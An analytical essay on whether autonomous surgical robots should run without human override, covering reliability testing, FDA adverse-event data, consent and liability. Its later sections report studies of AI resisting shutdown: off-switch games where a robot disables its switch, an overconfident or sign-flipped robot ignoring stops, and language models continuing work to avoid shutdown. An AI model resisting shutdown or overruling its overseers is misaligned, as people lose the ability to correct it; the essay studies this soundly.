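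A robot ten times safer than the test requires could still fail it by bad luck. If its true rate of serious harm is 1 in 10,000, it has a 26% chance of causing serious harm at least once over 3,000 operations.

The table also assumes that each operation is an independent test. Three thousand operations on similar patients in one hospital are weaker evidence than 3,000 spread over many hospitals, because similar operations might never expose some of the robot's weaknesses. Salako and Zhao (2022) found in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that assuming independence gives a suitably cautious answer in some cases but not all.

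A software update may force the developer to start testing over. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if engineers ran them on the same version of the software. Discarding all the earlier evidence seems wasteful when an update changes very little. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) worked out how to keep some evidence when operating conditions change. In their example, a driverless car has had no failures in winter, and an assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then count for about as much as 120 summer ones, and adding more winter driving soon stops helping. The researchers kept the software the same and left updates for later work, so nobody should apply that ratio to a surgical robot.

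Developers can also use other kinds of evidence, such as mathematical checks on part of the software. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) combines such evidence with a record of use that may include a few failures. If assessors already have good reason to trust a system, methods like this can reduce the testing needed to a feasible amount. The result usually goes into an assurance case, a structured argument that a system will be acceptably safe in its intended context (Porter, Habli and colleagues, *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, 2022). For a robot without override, that context would have to include the fact that nobody can step in.

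A large fleet could complete 3,000 operations in a few days, so reaching that number is easier than it sounds. But those operations are on patients, and some harms take time to appear. An injured bile duct can narrow gradually and cause no symptoms for months, and by then the manufacturer may have updated the software again.

### Results with a supervisor present

Developers will collect most of their early evidence with a surgeon standing by, and those results don't show how the robot performs alone. In the earlier example, where the surgeon catches 60 of the robot's 100 errors and interrupts 198 correct actions, the hospital would record 40 harmful errors and 258 interventions. Unless someone can work out what the robot would have done without each intervention, those records are consistent with anything from 40 to 298 errors by the robot alone.

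Supervisors also help in ways that nobody records as an intervention. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, built a robot that does an assistant's job during stitching, catching the loose thread and pulling it taut. Working alone on a silicone pad, the best version caught the thread in 15 of 20 attempts (75%). With a surgeon sewing alongside it, the robot managed 23 of 25 stitches (92%), partly because the surgeon nudged the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper, as surgeons do for human assistants. Both tests were small and the tasks differed slightly, but anyone who saw only the 92% would overestimate how well the robot works alone.

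A more ambitious experiment has the same limitation. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, trained a robot on recordings of a surgeon removing the appendix from live rabbits, then used it on four other rabbits. It completed three operations, including the cut with an electrically heated instrument, without the surgeon touching the arms' controls. In the fourth, a safety limit on one arm's joints halted the robot before it began, and the surgeon finished by hand.

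In every operation, the surgeon positioned the instruments, pressed a key to enter the current phase, and could take back control at any time. The robot had its own phase-recognition software, but with the endoscope used that day, its output matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time. In simulations, the robot safely reached the point of closing its instrument on the tissue in 81% of runs when given the correct phase, and in 25% when using phase-recognition software trained on video. The three successes out of four therefore depended on the surgeon as well as the robot.

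Driverless cars give a rough idea of what can happen when the human supervisor is removed. In San Francisco, test cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers, according to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024). Cars that Cruise ran with nobody at the wheel crashed significantly more often. The missing driver may not explain the difference, because the supervised cars were probably a mixture of mature and less mature systems, and the driverless ones had covered relatively few miles. Waymo's later record shows that driverless cars can do much better than Cruise's did. Still, the supervised results would have been a poor guide to how either company's driverless cars performed.

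### Patients unlike the training cases

A robot can make fewer serious errors than surgeons on average and still be worse for some patients. Suppose 95% of gallbladder patients have ordinary anatomy and 5% have an unusual arrangement of ducts. The robot makes a serious error in 0.1% of ordinary cases and 5% of unusual ones, while surgeons make one in 0.45% and 1.5%. Overall, the robot's rate is about 0.35% and the surgeons' is 0.5%, so premise 1 is true. But patients with unusual ducts are more than three times as likely to suffer a serious error with the robot as with a surgeon.

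These figures are invented, but robots do sometimes perform much worse when they encounter something unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues trained their robots with a blue surgical drape around the silicone pad. When they removed the drape, exposing the table and clutter beneath, the best robot's success rate fell from 75% to 50%, and another's fell from 65% to 10%. A surgeon would barely have noticed the change. When Yee and colleagues ran an earlier test on a dead rabbit, the phase-recognition software typically skipped ahead to the last phase, cutting, after about ten seconds and stayed there.

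Standard measures of accuracy may miss such problems. Yee and colleagues compared versions of their software by how closely each reproduced the surgeon's recorded movements, and the version with the lowest error was the most dangerous. As they retrained more of the network, the average error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated runs that ended with dangerous pressure where the instrument enters the body rose from 6% to 69%.

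General-purpose AI has a related weakness, even though it now solves famous problems in mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

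These models are not surgical systems, and Kelly and colleagues built their test from questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly. A robot trained on thousands of gallbladder operations might recognise a bile duct more reliably than a chatbot counts mugs. But the robot would also depend on cameras. A person who can count mugs in one picture can nearly always count them in another, so a surgeon might overestimate how well the robot's success with one patient predicts its success with the next.

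Guzman and colleagues point out that a robot's performance can also drift after a hospital buys it, when patients or ways of working change, and that software may work less well for groups who were underrepresented in its training data. Developers would need to report results separately for such groups. The 3,000 operations in the table would then apply to each group, which makes the counting problem worse.

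### One fault in every hospital

A common-cause failure is one fault that makes many robots, or a robot and its supervisor, fail at once. One flawed program contributed to both Boeing 737 MAX crashes. A surgeon's bad habit harms only that surgeon's patients, but a faulty update could reach every surgical robot of the same model overnight. If 1,000 robots each perform two operations a day and the fault seriously harms 1% of patients, it will harm 100 people in the first five working days.

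The obvious precaution is to install the update on a few robots first. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work on doing this with driverless cars, expanding the fleet as evidence of safe operation accumulates. With ten robots, the same fault would harm about one patient in the first week. But the manufacturer would also take longer to discover it. There is a 37% chance that no patient is harmed in that week, and it takes three weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

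Supervisors in each hospital provide another layer of protection, and the override inequality can be used to roughly estimate its value. For the supervisor in the worked example, with *G* = 10*L*, override does 140 units of net harm per 10,000 decisions when the robot's error rate is 0.1%. If occasional bad updates raise the error rate to 4%, override does 2,208 units of net good over the same number of decisions made under those updates. Override is then worthwhile overall only if the robot makes at least 6% of its decisions under a bad update, which would be a terrible record for a manufacturer. If a bad update makes the robot wrong half the time, the threshold falls to about 0.5%.

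Unless faults are frequent or very severe, common-cause failure is not a good reason to keep the override. Supervisors could also report a fault and get the whole fleet withdrawn, which would protect patients in other hospitals. An observer with no power to stop the robot could report the fault too, but too late for the patient being operated on.

A cyberattack is harder to allow for, because the attacker chooses when it happens and past performance is little help in estimating its likelihood. In 2015, security researchers at the University of Washington showed that someone who interfered with the network link to a remotely operated laboratory robot, which did not treat patients, could disrupt the operator's control or make the robot stop. An autonomous robot does not need a continuous link to a distant surgeon, which removes one weak point, but it still needs software updates and patients'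 scans. Guzman and colleagues warn that security breaches in networked surgical imaging could have immediate and severe consequences during an operation.

A surgeon beside the patient could stop a compromised robot, provided the stop button cuts the power without relying on the compromised software. A remote override could also help, but an attacker could try to use it too.

### What the FDA's reports show

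The main public record of surgical robots going wrong is the FDA's database of suspected problems with medical devices. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) found 10,624 reports in it about surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, when US surgeons performed more than 1.7 million robotic operations. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. These data are old, but a July 2026 review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, still calls them the most comprehensive on the subject.

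The figures can't show whether premise 1 is true. Surgeons steered nearly all of these robots, so the reports aren't evidence of how well a robot makes decisions. The database also has no comparison group of patients who had surgery without a robot. Many of the deaths may have had little to do with the machine. Alemzadeh and colleagues read the reports of 86 deaths up to 2012 and found that the people who filed them attributed half of the deaths to the inherent risks of surgery and 7% to mistakes by staff. Almost a third of the reports gave no usable cause.

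The counts are also too low. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the reports, and the malfunctions they reported amounted to 0.46% of operations. Hospitals that published their own figures found malfunctions in an average of 3% of operations.

The reports are more informative about how often a team has to switch to surgery without the robot. This happened in 780 cases, or about 1 operation in 2,200. Hospitals' own figures suggest that equipment failures force a switch in 0.9% of operations, or about 1 in 110. Better software would not stop an autonomous robot's cables from snapping. Newer machines break too. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found 546 problems in reports on robotic hip replacements from 2017 to 2021, and 304 of them were hardware failures during the operation.

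Taking over from a broken robot is different from overruling a working one, because nobody disputes that the broken robot has failed. A hospital could forbid surgeons to overrule the robot's decisions and still need a surgeon nearby in case it breaks down. A rule that let surgeons stop the robot only for faults would be hard to follow when it moved without a command, because they would have only a second or two to tell whether the movement was a fault or planned. Alemzadeh and colleagues counted 1,078 reports of instruments that moved without a command, failed to respond or otherwise malfunctioned, with 52 injuries and two deaths.

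### Surgeons haven't passed these tests either

Defenders of autonomous robots can reply that nobody holds surgeons to this standard. A surgeon who removes 200 gallbladders a year would need 15 years to complete 3,000 operations. Surgeons also see some rare anatomy for the first time in a living patient, and their earlier results still count after they change technique or return from a long illness.

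Surgeons also vary a great deal. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) notes that outcomes still depend heavily on the surgeon's skill and experience, even when the surgeon uses a robot. Yip and Das (2017), in *Robot Autonomy for Surgery*, add that quality varies between cities and remote areas, and that tired surgeons make more mistakes. In a 2013 study, John Birkmeyer and colleagues had surgeons rate videos of 20 of their peers in Michigan performing weight-loss surgery. Complications occurred in 14.5% of cases for the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons, compared with 5.2% for the highest-rated quarter. A robot that matched the highest-rated quarter would spare many patients harm.

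This is a fair objection to demanding near-certainty from robots, but it does little to establish premise 1, which requires a reliable error rate for surgeons as well as for the robot. Every copy of a robot also has the same weaknesses, while surgeons' weaknesses differ, which is a good reason to ask for more evidence about a robot than about any one surgeon.

Patients without access to a surgeon may die while researchers gather that evidence. In 2015, the Lancet Commission on Global Surgery estimated that five billion people lacked access to safe, affordable surgery when they needed it. Yip and Das suggest that fully autonomous robots could bring high-quality operations to remote areas. Suppose 1,000 people a year in a region without surgeons develop a condition that kills 10% of those left untreated, and a robot could operate with a death rate of 2%. Each year of delay would then lead to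 80 more deaths, even though a city hospital might rightly reject a robot with a 2% death rate.

But this is mainly an argument for using robots sooner. Where a surgeon is available, a hospital can introduce the robot under supervision and start saving lives while it collects evidence. The harm caused by delay is a reason to use a robot without override only where nobody could supervise it, even remotely. In those places, there would also be nobody to finish an operation if the robot broke down. If breakdowns stopped the robot from finishing 0.9% of operations, about nine of the 1,000 patients would be left partway through surgery each year. Even if all nine died, in addition to the 2%, the robot would still save about 70 lives a year.

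## Whether a machine that knows better should still accept being stopped

A robot could pass all these tests and still sometimes disagree with the surgeon beside it. Its designers must decide in advance what it does if the surgeon presses stop while its software rates the next cut as sound. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people actually have, study this choice with simple mathematical games. They ask when a machine has reason to defer, meaning to let a human stop it even when it expects its action to be good.

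The games describe software that can model its supervisor and work around an off switch. Nothing suggests that surgical robots such as STAR or SRT-H can do that. But a designer or regulator deciding whether to fit a stop button faces much the same calculation.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagined a robot whose only aim is to do what is best for a human. It is considering one action and is unsure how much that action is worth to the human. It has three options:

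- act at once, bypassing the human, for example by disabling the off switch;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- announce the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off.

A perfectly rational human allows the action if it is worth more than 0 and otherwise presses the switch. By waiting, the robot therefore secures the action's value when that is positive and 0 when it is negative. If *U* is the unknown value and E is the average over the robot's estimates,

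E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Waiting for a perfectly rational human is never worse than the robot's better option without the human. It is strictly better if the action has some chance of being good and some chance of being bad, even if the robot is 99% sure that it is good.

The proof works because the human's choice gives the robot information. If lightning switched the robot off at random, good and bad actions would be stopped alike, and the robot would do better to protect itself. A robot that is certain of its goal has no reason to treat a human's stop differently from lightning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore recommend building robots that are uncertain about their goals and that, when a human presses the switch, treat this as evidence that one of their estimates was wrong.

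Suppose a robot is about to clip a duct and has a 90% chance of having the right one. Clipping the right duct is worth +10 to the patient, clipping the wrong one is worth −40, and stopping is worth 0. Acting at once is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 on average. A perfect supervisor, who would allow every good clip and stop every bad one, would raise that average to 0.9 × 10 = 9.

### When the supervisor makes mistakes

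Suppose the supervisor makes the wrong choice a fraction *e* of the time, whichever duct it is. On average, the good clips then add 9(1 − *e*) and the bad ones that get through subtract 4*e*, so deferring is worth 9 − 13*e*. That is better than acting alone only if *e* is below 4/13, or about 31%.

Stopping may also do harm. If the robot has already cut an artery, stopping might be worth −6 instead of 0. Deferring is then worth 8.4 − 17.8*e*, and the threshold falls to about 19%.

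| Supervisor's error rate | Value of deferring if stopping is worth 0 | Value of deferring if stopping is worth −6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0 | 8.4 |
| 10% | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| 20% | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| 30% | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| 40% | 3.8 | 1.3 |

Acting alone is worth 5 in every row. The override inequality applies here too, with *G* = 40 and *L* = 10 when stopping is harmless. The answer can again change from one step of an operation to the next.

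Real supervisors usually miss errors and interrupt sound actions at different rates. When stopping is harmless, deferring would be worth slightly more than 5 with the rates from the dermatology trial and slightly less with those of the STITCHES surgeons.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a less harmful kind of human error, in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. With one setting of their model, the supervisor in this example would wrongly stop 27% of the good clips but allow only 2% of the bad ones, and deferring would be worth 6.5. Surgeons may not err this way, because surgeon and robot can share the most dangerous error in the example.

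In some cases the human is so unreliable that nobody would want the machine to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Defenders of autonomous surgery could say that robots will one day have as little reason to defer to surgeons, but the comparison works only if the robot's confidence is justified.

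Suppose the robot's software estimates a 99% chance that it has the right duct, when the true chance is 90%. The robot would calculate that acting alone is worth 9.5 and that deferring is better only if the supervisor errs less than about 4% of the time. It would therefore refuse a stop from a surgeon who errs 10% of the time, and the average value to the patient would be 5 instead of 7.7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and that one with too little confidence will be useless.

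### Robots with the wrong picture of what people want

In the off-switch game, the human can only allow or stop an action. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a human who gives orders, some of them mistaken, to a robot that learns the human's preferences from them. They proved that a robot acting on its best estimate of those preferences does at least as well as one that follows every order, and better if the human is not perfectly rational. An obedient robot can never outperform the person giving the orders, and a robot eventually gains more by departing from the orders when they are worse.

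This is the strongest theoretical support for letting a better robot overrule a surgeon, but it assumes the robot's model includes everything the human cares about. Milli and colleagues tested that assumption in simulations where a person's preferences depended on ten features of each action. Robots whose models lacked some of these features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always followed orders. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than the always-obedient robot.

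Suppose a robot is removing part of a thyroid gland, and its software scores blood loss, operating time and the amount of diseased tissue removed. The surgeon orders it to keep well away from the nerve to the vocal cords because the patient is a singer. Following the order takes longer and leaves some tissue behind. Since the software has no score for the patient's voice, it can only classify the order as a mistake.

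As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, and check whether its model can explain those orders. If it can't, the robot keeps obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should meanwhile "err on the side of obedience".

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considered an even simpler fault, in which a programmer gets a plus or minus sign wrong. In Carey's game, a robot chooses between a safe path worth 1 point and a risky path that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases the robot has the sign error. Its software then scores the −50 outcome as +54, so it takes the risky path whatever the human recommends.

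The disaster then happens in 5% of games and lowers the average score by 2.5 points. The maximum score is 2, so the average is negative however well the human plays. Adding a shutdown button makes no difference if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty software ranks the disaster above shutting down. If engineers hard-wire the robot to obey the button, the human can order the safe path and shut down any robot that ignores the order, which raises the average to 0.9.

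The problem returns if the robot can avoid the situations in which the button works. Carey tried two remedies. Rewarding the robot for shutting down made even a working robot shut down and achieve nothing. Making it indifferent to shutdown failed if it could gain anything by avoiding the button. The safeguard that Milli and colleagues proposed can fail too. If a robot's software cannot tell two actions apart, its model will seem to fit every order perfectly while the robot keeps carrying out the worse action.

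Carey argues that people need a stop button most when everything else has gone wrong, so it should not depend on the software that may have failed. Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the program is badly wrong. In surgery, a circuit that cuts the power is simple, but it could leave an artery open. A module that first finishes sealing the artery would need to recognise the artery, so it would no longer be simple or independent.

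Even correct software might not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if a robot could learn what people want another way, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide alone. Neth (2025) adds in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a robot might not value learning at all, or might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences by deferring.

### When each side knows something different

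In the original game, the human has all the relevant facts. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its main example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. The code is equally likely to suit only the old version of the user's operating system or only the new one. The assistant can see which code it has but doesn't know which version the user runs, while the user knows the version but can't see the code. The table gives the value of running the code, and not running it is worth 0.

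| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best by saying no on the old system and yes on the new one, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, because it then acts alone when the worst outcome is mild and asks when a mistake would crash the computer. So even a perfectly rational human who shares the machine's aims can be better off if the machine sometimes acts without permission.

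Garber and colleagues also proved that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can safely decide alone. When each side knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information can make it optimal for the machine to defer less often. Letting the machine send the human a short message can have the same effect. Better displays in the operating theatre would therefore not necessarily strengthen the case for a surgeon's veto, even if they led to better decisions overall.

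A surgical robot might measure forces the surgeon can't feel and detect dyes the surgeon can't see. The surgeon might know that the patient reacted badly to an earlier operation, or what the patient said that morning. Neither knows everything the other knows, so the result about deciding alone applies to neither. The model also assumes that pausing to ask does no harm, which is untrue when an artery is bleeding.

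### A patient who has refused blood

In the argument for removing the human, an error means a failure at the task the robot was built for. A low error rate therefore can't show that completing the task is good for the patient, and the conclusion that patients are safer depends on that assumption too.

Snider, Vega and colleagues (2024), in *In vivo evaluation of an adaptive resuscitation controller*, tested a device that treats severe blood loss in pigs. It adjusts the infusion rate according to how blood pressure responds to fluid, aiming for a target pressure. *In Vivo Evaluation of Two Hemorrhagic Shock Resuscitation Controllers* describes a pilot study of two controllers, each tested on five pigs. Each controller returned up to a litre of the pig's own blood, then switched to a salt solution. It aimed for the pig's normal pressure or 65 mmHg, whichever was lower, and maintained that pressure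 for an hour.

Suppose a hospital uses such a device on an unconscious patient who has refused blood transfusion. The device could hold the pressure at exactly 65 mmHg and make no technical error, yet still transfuse the patient against their wishes.

Suppose a device treats 10,000 patients, misses the target pressure in 10 of them, and gives blood to 20 others who had refused it. A technical audit would find 10 errors. There would be 30 if errors were judged by what the patients wanted, and a more accurate controller would not prevent the additional 20. If a doctor stepped in to protect those 20 patients, the audit would record 20 needless interventions, which the hospital might then cite as evidence for removing the doctor. Any comparison that scores a robot by its own target can go wrong in this way.

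Defenders of autonomy can fairly reply that the robot could be given the missing information. A setting could forbid blood, and the controllers in the pilot study could already use salt solution. Software might be more dependable than a tired doctor at honoring a refusal that designers have foreseen and staff have recorded.

One case shows how much depends on that record. According to the European Court of Human Rights' legal summary *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024), Pindo Mulla, a Jehovah's Witness in Spain, registered a directive in 2017 refusing blood even if her life was in danger, but accepting any treatment without it. The next year she needed emergency surgery at another hospital. Law & Religion UK's *Jehovah's Witnesses, emergency surgery and blood products* reports that three doctors there asked a duty judge for permission to give her blood if necessary. The judge authorised treatment,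 and she received transfusions. In its *Judgment concerning Spain* (2024), the European Court found that Spain had violated her rights because the decision to authorise treatment was made without essential information about her written wishes.

Humans had final control throughout, and they failed the patient. A machine that had to check the register before giving blood might have protected her better. But a machine that received the judge's authorisation and no directive would also have given the blood, and without a human override, nobody at the bedside could have stopped it when the directive turned up. Other wishes are harder to program. Some Jehovah's Witnesses accept their own blood back during an operation but not a donor's, and another patient may object to something no programmer has thought of.

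Accepting correction doesn't guarantee good results either. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that whether a machine responds to human control and whether it benefits people overall are logically independent. A blood controller with a stop button that always works still harms the patient if nobody who knows about the refusal is there to press it.

### A patient's orders and a clinician's

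So far "the human" has meant a supervisor, but patients give orders too. In the collection on machine medical ethics edited by van Rysewyk and Pontier, Hoorn imagines a care robot with accurate medical records looking after a person with advanced dementia. Because the human is mistaken and the machine is better informed, Hoorn asks "who should be controlling who?"

Hoorn proposes that the robot test the patient's mental abilities. If they are intact, the patient's autonomy comes first. Otherwise, the robot may put avoiding harm, doing good or treating people fairly ahead of what the patient says.

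The test would be hard to carry out. In one of Hoorn's examples, a robot is feeding a patient who starts using the fork as a comb, with mashed potato still on it. She may be confused or simply enjoying herself. Hoorn also lists 24 ways to rank the four principles and suggests that a Buddhist ranking might put autonomy last, so two competent designers could build robots that treat the same patient differently. A program that Hoorn helped develop gave the same answers as medical ethics committees on six cases, but six are too few to show that a robot could judge when to overrule a patient.

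Patients who understand their situation may refuse treatment even if the refusal is unwise, and proof that a robot would choose better for them does not take that right away. A clinician's authority to stop a robot rests on skill and on acting for the patient, so evidence that clinicians intervene badly weakens it. Premise 1 compares the robot only with the clinician, so it does not affect the right of a patient who can still decide.

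In practice, a surgeon may use the same button to stop a suspected technical mistake and to stop treatment the patient no longer wants. During a cataract operation under local anaesthetic, a surgeon might stop the robot because an instrument looks badly placed or because the patient has asked to stop. A patient under general anaesthetic can't ask and depends on somebody else to act on their wishes. If a hospital removed the button because surgeons are poor judges of technique, it would also remove the patient's means of stopping the treatment.

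### Refusing an order and refusing to stop

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that a useful machine must sometimes refuse an order, and sets out when people may overrule the refusal. A user may insist if the order endangers only the user, or if the machine objects on legal or ethical grounds, but not if the order would endanger other people, because they have not agreed to the risk. The machine must give its reasons, and whoever overrules it must have the authority to do so and accept liability.

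They give the example of a medical robot that refuses a risky approach a surgeon considers necessary. They treat the risk as a danger to the user, and say the robot should obey if the user insists. But the user here is the surgeon, while the risk is to the patient. If the patient counts as another person, their rule implies that the robot should not obey even if the surgeon insists. The patient's consent would have to settle the matter, and an anaesthetised patient can give it only beforehand.

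The ten examples also all involve refusing to do something, such as fetching a beer or making an illegal U-turn. If a surgical robot refuses to cut, the patient is usually no worse off for the moment, and the surgeon can pick up a scalpel. But if it refuses to stop cutting, it may do something irreversible while the surgeon is still objecting. Good reasons for letting machines refuse other orders therefore don't automatically justify letting them refuse an order to stop.

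### Who decides that the human is unreliable

A robot that can refuse a stop has to estimate how often the surgeon is wrong. If it has misidentified a duct, it will count the surgeon's correct objection as an error, and after several such objections it will rate the surgeon as incompetent. The same mistake would then corrupt both the robot's plan and its estimate of the surgeon's reliability.

Observing a surgeon for longer may not show a robot what the surgeon wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that choosing the simplest explanation of a fallible person's behavior does not reveal that person's preferences. If a surgeon stops a robot that is about to remove some tissue, the robot can't tell from the button press alone whether the surgeon has misjudged the anatomy or is protecting something the robot's software doesn't score.

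Formal guarantees of good shutdown behaviour can depend on assuming that the hard cases don't arise. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a robot that learns human values will respect a shutdown request. One condition is that the human never requests a needless shutdown, but under premise 2 clinicians sometimes do. The robot design in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) would probably accept a pause unless it took too much power, even temporarily, from people who rely on the robot. A patient in the middle of an operation relies heavily on the robot, so it might refuse to stop when a surgeon most wanted it to.

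Software can also keep running after it is told to stop, even if nobody designed it to. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 language models worked through maths problems and learned partway that requesting the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, which newer ones have since overtaken, kept working in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% or less in two of them, but only to 72% in the third. Thorstad considers this weak evidence of a general tendency, partly because other researchers eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. The experiment is a reason to test a surgical robot's stop button rather than rely on instructing the robot to allow a shutdown.

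A regulator that approves a device without a stop button is doing something different. The designers of the bionic pancreas, for example, decided that users could not change a dose, and the pump does not assess its user's competence. A regulator can measure how often surgeons catch errors and how often they interrupt a robot that is acting correctly, using evidence that doesn't come from the robot's own software. It can also consult patients, and reverse its decision if the results are bad. It could still make a mistake if it judged a device only by the device's own target, as happened in the audit of the blood controller.

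A regulator could also decide separately for each step of an operation whether the robot must accept being stopped. Thorstad defines the shutdown problem relative to circumstances, so a machine must accept being stopped in some situations but not necessarily all. For example, the regulator might require a robot to obey a stop at any time before the first clip, but allow it to finish sealing an artery before halting. A robot that followed this rule would be working as approved, while one that ignored a stop it was supposed to obey would be faulty even if its action turned out well, because nobody could rely on the stop button the next time.

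## Responsibility, consent and the law

Suppose a regulator had all the evidence it could want, and that evidence showed that patients did better when nobody could stop the robot. Under Premise 4, that final control should belong to whoever makes patients safest by holding it, the robot should then have final control. Many people would still object. Some would object because they doubted the evidence, and better evidence could change their minds. Others think that a person must answer for what happens in an operation, or that the choice belongs to the patient, and clinical trials can't disprove either view.

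### When nobody is to blame

If a surgeon carelessly cuts the main bile duct, the patient can sue and a licensing board can stop the surgeon from operating. It is less obvious who should answer for the same injury when an unsupervised robot causes it. If no person can fairly be held responsible, the harm is called a responsibility gap.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He started from the ordinary idea that people are responsible for a machine only as far as they can predict and control it. A machine that keeps learning in use can act on rules that nobody wrote or could have foreseen, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator has enough control to deserve the blame. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that the programmer can't foresee what the weapon will do, the commanding officer doesn't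 choose its targets, and punishing the machine itself makes no sense. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

*The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery* (2024), a systematic review, reports that most writers on surgical robots agree someone must be responsible whatever the circumstances. It also describes responsibility as closely tied to control, so the question of who is responsible bears on whether a human should be able to override the robot.

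The responsibility gap is probably narrower in surgery than in Matthias's example. A manufacturer can freeze a robot's software before selling it, so that the version in the hospital is the one it tested. If the tests showed that the robot would seriously injure about 1 patient in 1,000, neither the manufacturer nor the hospital can call such an injury unforeseeable. They accepted that risk without knowing which patient would be injured.

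Companies and hospitals can also take on responsibility in advance. Under a policy the American Medical Association adopted in 2019, developers of autonomous AI must accept liability for its failures and carry insurance. The policy adds that anyone who requires doctors to use an AI system in a way that prevents them from reducing its risks should be liable. That seems to include a hospital that forbids its surgeons to stop a robot. In the EU, a revised directive is due to make manufacturers liable for defective software in products sold after 9 December 2026, even if they were not negligent.

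After a death, a family may want somebody to admit a mistake as well as pay compensation. If everyone did their job properly and the robot still failed, there may be no mistake to admit. The same is true when a careful surgeon loses a patient to a rare complication. Hospitals already accept some harms for which nobody deserves blame, so the possibility of another such harm is a weak reason to keep a human in control.

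Keeping a surgeon in control so that a person is answerable can also harm patients. In the earlier worked example, when the robot's error rate was 0.1% and a missed error was ten times as bad as a needless intervention, human override caused 140 units of net harm per 10,000 decisions. Someone who still wants the surgeon to have control in that case, purely for accountability, must think accountability is worth that harm. This view is coherent and doesn't depend on the robot being unsafe, but the patients who are harmed might not share it.

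### Meaningful human control

*Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019) presents the best-developed alternative to premise 4 for surgical robots. It takes the idea of meaningful human control from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2013 the campaign group Article 36 pointed out that a person who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else, is involved in the decision without really controlling it. A person has meaningful control only if they have the knowledge, time and means to affect the outcome, so that they can fairly be held responsible for it.

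Ficuciello and colleagues work out what this requires of a surgeon at each level of autonomy. Some Level 1 robots resist when the surgeon moves an instrument towards a forbidden region, and the surgeon must be able to overrule that resistance. With a Level 2 robot, the surgeon watches without touching the controls and must be ready to take over promptly. At Level 3, the surgeon must understand why the robot proposes a plan and how the plan compares with the alternatives. Within the same level, the surgeon must watch more closely when a robot sews bowel than when it mills bone, because soft tissue moves less predictably.

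These duties determine who is to blame. A surgeon who neglects them may be responsible if more careful supervision might have prevented the harm. A surgeon who carried them out can rebut the accusation, and responsibility may pass to someone else, such as the manufacturer. This rule seems fair, but applying it requires knowing whether a careful surgeon could have caught the error in time, and nobody has measured this for autonomous surgical robots.

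Ficuciello and colleagues acknowledge that meaningful human control can conflict with what is best for the patient. One of their examples is microsurgery, such as joining tiny blood vessels, which few surgeons can do. A robot could let less experienced surgeons offer these operations to many more patients. But if only an expert microsurgeon can supervise the robot properly, insisting on meaningful control would keep the operations scarce.

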